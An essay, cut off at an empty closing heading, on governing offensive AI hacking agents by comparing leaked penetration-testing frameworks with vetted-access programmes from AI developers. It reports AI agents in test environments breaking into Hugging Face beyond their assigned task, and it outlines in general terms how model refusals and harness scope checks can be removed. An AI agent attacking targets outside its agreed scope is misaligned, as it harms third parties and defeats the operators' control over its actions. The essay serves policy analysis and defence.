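# What cracked penetration-testing frameworks teach about governing offensive AI coding agents

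## Penetration-testing frameworks, cracked copies and AI coding agents

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, in which the owner hires people to break in and report the weaknesses they used. A red team imitates a real attacker, often for weeks and without warning the staff who guard the network, so that the owner learns whether those staff would notice. Both kinds of tester rely on commercial software, and since the mid-2010s criminals have used unlicensed copies of it to attack companies, hospitals and governments. AI coding agents can now do much of the same work, so their developers face the software vendors' problem of how to supply defenders while keeping the tools from criminals.

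### One authorised exercise

When a bank hires a red team, the two sides first sign a contract that lists the systems the team may attack, the dates, and whom to call if something breaks. Without that contract, attacking those systems would be a crime in most countries.

The team then sets up a framework, a software package for running such an attack. One part is the control server, a computer from which the team sends orders and reads results. The other is the implant, a small program that has to run on a machine inside the bank. It often arrives as an email attachment and starts running when an employee opens it. From then on, it contacts the control server at intervals to collect any waiting orders, carries them out and sends back the output.

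The first machine the team enters is seldom its final target. The team uses the implant to see what else the employee's laptop can reach and which passwords or access rights it holds, then uses those to place implants on further machines. Security people call this lateral movement, and they call going from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's privilege escalation. After some days the team may control an account that opens the payments system, the goal the bank set. It then stops, records proof, removes its implants and writes a report on what worked, what the bank's defenders saw, how fast they reacted and what to repair first.

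A ransomware gang, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, reaches those files by much the same route as in the bank's exercise. The National Crime Agency, the British police body for serious and organised crime, describes how gangs use Cobalt Strike, the best known of the frameworks. A deceptive email installs its implant, Beacon, which gives the gang remote access. The gang then examines the machine, brings in ransomware, and steals data with which to extort the victim. The attack differs from the exercise only in how it ends, which the person at the control server decides. Permission separates the two uses, and the framework has no means of checking whether its user has it.

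The tools, training guides and videos that come with legal versions of Cobalt Strike also help criminals. The National Crime Agency says that because of these materials, criminals need little skill or money to use the software.

### The commercial tools and their licences

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012. Fortra, an American security company, has owned it since 2020 and sells it to red teams, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Chetan Nayak wrote a younger rival, Brute Ratel C4, and sells it to red teams through the company Dark Vortex. It first appeared in December 2020 and was designed specifically to avoid detection by antivirus software and by the monitoring programs that companies run on each machine, according to *Brute Ratel C4* (2023), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack tools. Its implants are called badgers.

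Nighthawk is a framework from the British security consultancy MDSec for red teams that test well-defended networks. Shellter has the narrower job of wrapping another program, such as an implant, so that security software is less likely to stop it. The Shellter Project sells the paid edition to professional testers. Defenders have a reason to buy tools that evade detection, because a bank that has only faced attacks its antivirus recognises has learned little about the others. Evasion is worth at least as much to criminals, and copies of Cobalt Strike, Brute Ratel and Shellter all reached them.

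Vendors try to prevent this at the sale by checking who the buyer is, and afterwards with a licence check, which is code that looks for proof of a valid purchase, such as a key or a licence file with an expiry date, and stops the program if it finds none. A cracked copy is one that somebody has altered to run without a valid licence. Downloaded software in general has this weakness because the check runs on the user's own computer, where the user controls the program and everything around it.

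A validly licensed copy can also leak, if a customer resells it or a thief takes it from the customer's machine. Here, "leaked copy" means any copy, cracked or validly licensed, held by anyone the vendor did not approve.

Some remedies remain after a copy has leaked, though none gives the vendor back control of it. The vendor may have placed a watermark in the tool or its output, an identifier that points to one licence or customer. Defenders can write detection signatures, which are patterns in files, memory or network traffic that identify the tool. Companies or police can attempt a takedown, the removal of a criminal server or domain through its host, a registrar, a court or a police operation.

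### Model, harness, account

An offensive AI coding agent is an AI system that can plan, write and run code to find or exploit flaws in software. The model itself only takes in text and produces text, so it can propose a command but cannot run it. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the command and gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker*, a security vendor's survey of these products, describes the usual cycle. A person states a goal, such as assessing a web application. The model breaks the goal into tasks and picks a tool for the first one, often the same scanner a human tester would use. The harness runs the tool and returns the output. The model reads it, the harness stores the important results, and the model revises the plan. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or a limit the operator set. The model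 then writes the report. Some harnesses divide the work among several copies of a model, where one coordinates and the others scout, exploit or document.

A penetration-testing framework, like the one in the bank exercise, carries out commands, and someone at the control server has to know which ones to give. With an AI agent, the model supplies much of that knowledge.

The harness and the model can come from different sources. CyberStrike, an open-source harness, works with more than 800 models from 144 providers by Resecurity's count. Another, T3MP3ST, has no model of its own and runs on coding agents the user already has. It also contains a check that refuses public targets outside the agreed scope. An attacker can remove this check, as Resecurity points out, just as people have long removed licence checks from software.

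How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on where the model runs. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the computers of the developer or a cloud provider, and users reach the model through an account. The developer can see their requests, refuse some of them and close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware, so the developer has no account to close.

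Safeguards are either refusals trained into the model or separate filters that block dangerous requests. Both can be strong on a hosted model but still incomplete. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also allows less from accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more of what they do.

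The same mechanisms can loosen the rules for chosen customers. Vetted access means giving a capability, or reduced safeguards, only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI uses a programme named Daybreak to give approved security users a version of its newer GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests, and continues to monitor those users.

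### What the agents can do

The best evidence on the strongest models comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before and after release. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The institute reported that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

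The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder test that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures.

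| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

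Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of what a member of the public could get from the same model. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. They had no login credentials, but they began close to the equivalent of the point in the bank exercise where an implant is already running on somebody's laptop. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. No security team was watching, as Thesis9 notes, so the test leaves open whether the models would have escaped notice, which is much of what a red team exists to find out. However, the institute regards the result as a lower bound on the models' abilities.

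A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests where the limits lay in the autumn. It used FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, Elite. The labels seem to be a rough guide to difficulty at best, since both models did better on Hard than on Medium, but GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three classes. The paper does not report results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Elite result may already be out of date.

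Defenders use the same skill. In a two-week sprint, AI Security Institute staff used a range of leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of the institute's own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real ones. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a speech in which Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, pointed to the volume of repairs across the industry. He said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

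Criminals are also using agents, though cruder ones. The most prominent is Artex, an open-source harness (the FBI and the NCSC call it a framework) that can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes how its developer published it in August 2026 and withdrew it after reports of abuse, by which time copies had already spread widely. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI's alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), reports that Artex was used to steal about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. It adds that researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet in early November.

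By 5 December the bureau was treating Artex as one example of a broader shift. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports largely automated campaigns against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is simply the term that an executive order requires American agencies to use for AI, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.)

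Yet the NCSC found that none of the attacks it had seen exploited new weaknesses. Martin (2026) summarises its account in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*: the agents are fast, exhaustive and cheap, they run on open models or on access from illegal resellers, and they are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, at least for now. Such attacks fall far short of original research against a hardened network. This is probably partly because of the targets, since an attacker who finds a forgotten key needs nothing cleverer. But it may also be partly because of the models criminals can get and the safeguards on them, and both depend on how developers distribute their models.

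People disagree about how developers could give defenders agents this capable without making them easy for criminals to reuse. Some favour vetted access, some favour open release, and others would withhold the capability. The history of the leaked frameworks bears on five questions that divide them: whether vetting keeps criminals out, whether anyone can trace a leaked copy to its source, whether detection signatures and takedowns make a leaked tool less effective, whether a hosted agent leaks the way a downloaded program does, and whether criminals who lose one tool switch to another.

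## The case for giving the capability to vetted defenders

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer a version of their strongest models that refuses fewer hacking requests, but only to customers they have vetted. The argument for doing this is mainly that defenders have limited time to prepare. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026), OpenAI predicts that attackers will use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, sometimes with nobody directing the attack. It therefore wants to "put frontier intelligence in the hands of trusted defenders everywhere" before that happens.

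In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that the head start would last 6 to 12 months, after which many other companies would have models as capable as its own Claude Mythos and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Strong rivals appeared sooner. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September with the top rating on its own scale of cyber capability, and that Google launched Gemini 4 Argon the same month. Both companies kept the less restricted versions for vetted users, so the forecast about missing safeguards has not come true for them.

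A head start is valuable because a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker, whatever tool the attacker gets later. The argument can therefore hold even if vetting sometimes fails. If a gang obtains the model in the fourth month, defenders have still had three months to find and repair flaws. But finding flaws protects them much less if they don't repair them.

The other half of the case is that a request to build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, can read the same whether it comes from a bank's red team or a ransomware gang. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's public models block most cyber work. The block also stops the red team, and Anthropic holds that "defenders also need access to the best tools and most powerful capabilities". Checking the customer establishes who is asking and what they do for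 a living, which the request doesn't show.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how this worked in May. GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw under ordinary access, but wrote it under vetted access. When OpenAI asked for the exploit to be run against a live target, GPT-5.5 with vetted access offered a safe check of the user's own systems instead. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of customers, built the attack. Nothing in the published exchange showed that the user had permission to attack that target, and OpenAI was relying on what it had learned about the customer beforehand.

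Some defenders do not need direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that such access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. A user who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has far less opportunity for misuse. In August Anthropic therefore let its business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes but does not let users instruct the model. Full vetting is then needed only for people whose work requires direct access, such as penetration testers.

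### How MDSec sells Nighthawk

MDSec used Nighthawk in its own red team before it began selling the framework in 2021. By then it had watched criminals abuse other frameworks for years, and it designed its sales rules in response to that abuse. MDSec's *Nighthawk* describes those rules. MDSec wrote it after Proofpoint, another security company, analysed an exercise by one of Nighthawk's legitimate customers and predicted that criminals would notice the tool.

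MDSec asks each prospective buyer of Nighthawk for its company registration details, the places where people will use the software, the company's ultimate owner, and documents about the intended use. It asks about ownership because it expects criminals to try shell companies and resellers. It then judges whether the company is real and likely to use Nighthawk for lawful red-team work. Export licences also limit where MDSec can sell.

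MDSec requires buyers to take at least three seats, which rules out individuals, contractors and one-person red teams. People have publicly criticised the company for this. MDSec responds that the price and the minimum leave mostly established red teams, which are easier to vet and are the customers it wants. The rule is crude because a lone tester may be honest, but lone testers also have fewer records for MDSec to check.

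MDSec does not let anyone try Nighthawk on their own computers. It considers self-hosted trials one of the most likely ways for a product to leak, and cites Cobalt Strike as an example. Most prospective buyers get a two-hour online demonstration instead, which also lets MDSec see who they are. If a vetted buyer insists on using the product before paying, which is rare, MDSec provides an isolated lab on its own machines. The buyer first signs a confidentiality agreement and promises not to take the software out of the lab or reverse-engineer it.

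After the sale, customers download Nighthawk and its updates through accounts that require a second proof of identity besides the password. MDSec avoids simple download forms and API keys, which are secret strings that identify one program to another, because someone could share or lose a key and MDSec would not know who had used it. Each build is unique and watermarked. The software also needs a licence file that expires with the licence, and MDSec reserves the right to revoke the licence of any customer who misuses the software.

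MDSec had seen no abuse of Nighthawk when it wrote this, but it conceded that people can crack any licensing system ("we're hackers after all!"). Its argument depends on the combination of layers, most of which apply before the customer has the software.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gave Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. A separate early scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, loosened the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic merged the two schemes on 6 October. Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier of the new programme, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

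As of early December, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had three tiers, according to its help page (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three included Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but they differed in how far Anthropic relaxed the cyber safeguards.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
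| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, building exploits and offensive tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most dangerous techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows government photo ID, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number as well. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

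The Red Team tier requires much more. A company with its own red team must document its security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its leader, give a rough headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show evidence of skill, such as its testers' professional certificates, their published research or a redacted report from an earlier test. An outside testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must be at least a year old, have public information about its services, employ two certified testers, and provide a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, and says a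 LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access, which is meant for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and money transfers between banks. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to attack such systems and say what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing, so operating a power grid is not enough by itself to qualify.

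The user limits in the upper tiers are backed by restrictions and a penalty. An organisation may add only people from the team named in its application, and in Claude Console, which companies use to connect their own software to the models, every administrator counts towards the limit. An organisation that exceeds the limit in Console loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

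A thief who takes over an approved account inherits its permissions. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, in every tier. The upper two tiers require a phishing-resistant form, such as a hardware key that will not work on a fake login page. Until 15 December, Defense Access customers may use API keys that expire within seven days. After that date, they too need phishing-resistant logins and may no longer use long-lived keys. The help page is inconsistent about API keys for the upper tiers. Under the application checklist, customers need new keys at least every seven days, but under the set-up instructions they must turn API keys off altogether.

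Customers in the upper tiers must also attest that they run background checks, use devices the organisation controls and restrict outgoing network connections. Anthropic can see the number of users and the key settings in the Console, but it seems to rely largely on the customer's word for the background checks.

Anthropic keeps customers' data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt from this when they use the programme internally. Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent research into flaws. A firm that tests clients' networks needs a second approval for that service, and its clients may receive only finished work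 that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let a firm's customers instruct the model directly.

Since the October launch, Anthropic has added the newer Mythos 5.2 and announced the stricter login rules for December. High demand has pushed reviews for the Red Team tier past their two-week target.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI divides its programme into two tiers. In August it presented Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, covering work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red was for building and testing exploits and for authorised attacks, and came with models trained specially for security. By 30 November, OpenAI's help page gave the following arrangement.

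| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

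Blue therefore loosens restrictions on the older and smaller models but leaves the strongest ones mostly as the public gets them. OpenAI has been widening access a little. On 5 November it extended early testing of Astra for defensive work under Blue to more organisations and individual researchers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

OpenAI has restricted individuals' access to Red. In its August announcement, it offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though some still held Red as an exception. OpenAI is now close to reserving the most dangerous access for organisations, as MDSec did with its seat minimum and Anthropic did with its two upper tiers.

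After approval, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user then has to switch it on before making a request. OpenAI also checks identity, monitors use and has customers attest to the purpose of their work. Since 1 September it has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. Customers may not resell the access, pass it through to others or build it into a product for outsiders. No purchase or contract guarantees approval.

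The tightest rules apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November to a select group of Red customers, with the rest of the tier to follow over the coming weeks. A customer's own software can send requests to this model only from approved networks, so a stolen key should not work on a thief's computer. Defenders of critical infrastructure have their own Red group.

Vetting customers also cannot remove the risk that an honest customer's agent will attack something outside the agreed targets. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing a task OpenAI had set. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a hard assignment, placed easily compromised services around it, and counted any attack on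 them as a violation. Riley reports that without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber strayed in 0.07% of the graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With instructions, GPT-6 Cyber strayed in none. That is a large improvement, although the test is OpenAI's own and the model's training drew on the same kind of failure.

Google's version is the Fairwind Program, through which vetted defenders can use Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails, according to Shao.

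### The controls compared

The companies do not explain the purpose of every rule, so some entries in the last column below are inferences from how the rule works.

| Control | Nighthawk | Anthropic's programme | Daybreak | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Company, user locations, ultimate owner | Photo identity document or business registration; US government involved at the top tier | Identity and trust verification | A criminal buying under a false name or through a shell company |
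| Purpose check | Documents on intended use | Description of the work; proof of testing experience for Red Team Access | Review of planned use; legal attestation | A real company buying for unlawful attacks |
| Minimum size or status | Three seats | Organisations only in the upper two tiers | Organisations only for new Red applicants | A lone buyer with little to check |
| Cap on users | None published | 75 or 25 in the upper tiers | No published number; administrators choose users and projects | Access spreading inside an approved customer |
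| Product stays with the seller | During trials only | Always | Always | Somebody copying the product |
| Login rules | Named download accounts with a second proof of identity | Phishing-resistant logins in the upper tiers; short-lived keys or none | Phishing-resistant logins; approved networks for GPT-6 Cyber | Theft or sharing of an account |
| Limits on serving others | None published | Separate approval for each service or product | Not allowed under Daybreak approval | A customer passing the capability to strangers |
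| Monitoring | None published | Data retention and review, with exemptions | Misuse monitoring | An approved customer misusing the product |
| Withdrawal | Revocable licence | Anthropic can narrow or end access at any time | OpenAI can close the account | Continued misuse after discovery |

MDSec, Anthropic and OpenAI run similar checks before a sale, though MDSec's may be more thorough for an ordinary buyer, since it asks who ultimately owns the company and usually meets the customer in an online demonstration. The companies differ more in what they can control after the sale. MDSec hands over a program, then relies on watermarks to trace copies and on its power to revoke the licence. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to hosted models, so they can allow or refuse each request and set rules about networks, numbers of users and particular kinds of work.

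They are also trying to reach far more people than MDSec, which can turn away small teams because it needs only enough customers to support a product. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Many maintainers of widely used software are volunteers working alone, whom a three-seat minimum would exclude. A programme that decides on them within two days cannot investigate each one in much depth.

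Anthropic and OpenAI address this with tiers. They check the largest group lightly and give it the least access, so that a wrong decision does less harm. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in one test, Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 tasks for Opus 5.5 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. The upper tiers therefore depend much more on Anthropic judging the customer correctly.

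### What vetted users have found

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. By early June its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

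The benefits also reached organisations outside the group. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that large American banks hurried to deal with the many flaws Mythos had uncovered, and that the findings then passed to smaller banks without access to the model. Anthropic at first required partners to keep findings inside the programme, but by June it allowed them to tell regulators, software maintainers and the public if they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure.

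In October Anthropic reported much larger totals. Its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

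OpenAI's best-documented early result came from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to get past one of V8's protective barriers, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. Because the researchers were OpenAI's own staff, the episode is evidence that the model is useful to skilled defenders but provides little evidence of how well vetting works. The evidence from outside customers is mainly testimony. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, told OpenAI that the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do in weeks of on-and-off attempts.

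Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and its developer, Mozilla, has already shipped fixes for many of them. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. A July study using GPT-5.6 Sol produced less than a fifth as many kernel exploits. If the two studies were run under similar conditions, having a model a few months ahead of others gives a considerable advantage. The exploits would also be valuable to criminals, because they let someone with ordinary access to a machine take full control of it.

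Defenders must also repair the flaws they find, and the evidence on repairs is much weaker. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A month later Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an analysis of the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks flaws and their repair. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn reports from the ledger's 7,349 entries, which left 5,276. The ledger marked 217 of these, or about 4%, as fixed. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, and only 15 had become fixes over the same period.

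The ledger and the survey measure different things. A bank can repair a flaw in its own code without the repair appearing in Anthropic's ledger, so the 129,000 may include many repairs that nobody outside can count. But the ledger is the part of the record that outsiders can check, and it shows a large backlog. The flaws may also matter less than their number suggests. In September Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. The count doesn't show whether defenders fixed the others in time or attackers had little interest in them.

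Human review is the bottleneck. By October, Anthropic's scanning had produced more than 29,000 possible flaws, and the company had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, and it launched a free scanner that let maintainers request and sort findings themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By 6 November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity.

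## The case for open release

Every vetting scheme turns away some honest people, and the checks take time even for those who pass. Supporters of open release would publish the tool instead, so that anyone can download it, read its code and change it. For an AI agent, this can mean publishing the harness, the model's weights or both, though the best-known open hacking agents consist only of a harness.

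### From Metasploit to BloodHound

HD Moore started Metasploit, a free framework with many ready-made exploits, as a weekend project. The security company Rapid7 acquired it in 2009. In Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012), Moore recalls "a lot of pushback early on" and replies that attackers already had their own tools.

Rapid7's *Security Death Match* (2012) makes the case for open release, though Rapid7 admits that the blog post was always going to favour Metasploit. Rapid7 estimated that the security industry was usually a month to a year behind criminals and took its ideas from them. It also argued that a high price would do little to stop criminals, because they earned more than the average security professional had to spend.

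Rapid7 thought free exploits would damage the criminal market, where a good unpublished exploit sold for $20,000 to $250,000. It also thought they put pressure on software companies, which had often known about a flaw for months but rushed out a fix once Metasploit included an exploit for it. Moore told Computerwoche that he had put the same pressure on browser makers, finding more than 100 flaws and running a month-long campaign to get developers to act, which mostly worked.

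These arguments are stronger against high prices than against vetting, since a gang that can afford a licence still has to pass as a real company. They also concern exploits, which lose most of their value once users install the patch, whereas an AI agent stays useful because it can look for the next flaw.

Another of Rapid7's objections does apply to vetting. A vendor that chooses its customers also chooses which governments may have an exploit and which of their opponents may not. AI developers can face such choices under orders from their own government. In June 2026, an American export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, which nobody could have done with a tool that customers had downloaded.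 The government lifted the directive on 30 June.

SpecterOps, whose technology chief praised OpenAI's restricted model, also has a long record of publishing tools. *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, by co-founder Frank (2026), describes PowerView, which let an attacker inside a company's Windows network find privileged users and map how accounts and machines were connected. Once it was public, defenders could reproduce the techniques, test their controls and write detections. PowerView then became the basis for BloodHound, which displays the chains of permissions leading to a company's most important systems so that defenders can break them. Windows also gained better logging of PowerShell, the scripting language that PowerView used. SpecterOps' *A Push Toward Transparency* (2018) attributes PowerShell's improved security to information sharing, though the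 company benefited from that sharing.

Defenders outnumber attackers, which supports open release if publication lets every defender learn from the same tool. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) includes this numerical advantage among nine arguments that AI favours defence, but also gives nine that it favours offence, and concludes that it will not simply favour one side. Defenders' numbers help only if they can act on what they learn, and Lohn notes that smaller organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented staff.

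Free tools may serve as training for people with little money. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), a map of arguments on both sides, includes the claim that shared code lets underprivileged people learn modern techniques and prove their skill by publishing their own code. The same reasoning applies to security workers in poorer countries, who may struggle to pay for a commercial licence or produce the certificates needed for vetting.

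Publication also exposes a tool to security software companies. When Outflank (2021) began selling its private toolset to other red teams, it marketed it to testers whose public tools, and even some commercial ones, were being flagged. Outflank had a product to sell, but its pitch relied on the belief, shared by supporters of open release, that defenders learn to recognise public tools.

### The makers of open AI agents

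Alias Robotics applies the older argument for open release to CAI, its open-source AI harness. *CAI* (2025) gives two reasons for publishing the code. The first is "Democratizing Cybersecurity AI", so that advanced tools do not belong only to states and well-funded companies. The second is transparency. The developers tested closed and open-weight models and found large differences between vendors' claims and the models' performance. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* likewise argues that hacking in general gives outsiders a way to disprove a company's claim that its product is secure.

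CAI is free for research. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to using it, asks readers not to use the source code for cybercrime, but the request does not prevent them from doing so.

Some researchers build their own agents because the commercial ones refuse to help. The developers of ARTEMIS, a penetration-testing agent, considered Claude Code the closest existing system in design, but *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that offensive tasks triggered refusals. In *RedTeamLLM*, Challita and Parrend (2025) argue that researchers must develop such systems before criminals use the approach. This is a good reason to build an agent but a weaker reason to publish it.

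A harness can supply much of an agent's ability. Riegler and colleagues planted nine weaknesses in a program and gave it to a small model with 1.2 billion parameters. The system found all nine with a full set of hand-built tools, but without them the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. The experiment used a single target, but it suggests that restricting access to the strongest models still leaves a good deal of capability available. Riegler and colleagues call restrictions on models necessary but insufficient, and would make whoever builds the harness responsible for assessing what the whole system can do. That duty would also fall on people who publish harnesses.

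### Teaching agents to hack without releasing them

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues for something quite different from open release, despite its title. The paper begins with the cost of labour. A sophisticated attack used to take skilled people a long time, so criminals either concentrated on a few valuable victims or sent the same crude attack to thousands. An AI agent can adapt its attack to each of those thousands at little extra cost, so the criminal can make a profit even if most attempts fail.

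The paper then identifies a weakness in each of the safeguards AI developers use. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data does not remove a model's general ability to reason about code. An attacker who holds the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals. Output filters may miss an attack divided into harmless-looking steps, and attackers can avoid them by running the model on private hardware. Access controls work only until somebody leaks the model, copies it or builds another. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need offensive agents of their own to predict how criminals will attack.

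Developers would keep the attacking agents under tight control. They would test each version and assign it to a release tier according to its ability. They would keep the attacking agent in an audited cyber range, cut off from the public internet, and log everything it did. They would use those logs to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and release these defensive agents widely.

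Zhuo and colleagues also believe that determined criminals will get the tools anyway, but they would not publish the attacking agent. Their plan depends on containment, which failed in the Hugging Face break-in. It also assumes that developers can separate repair from attack, which may be difficult because an agent that can explain the cause of a flaw can already supply part of what an attacker needs.

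### The dispute over open-source tools

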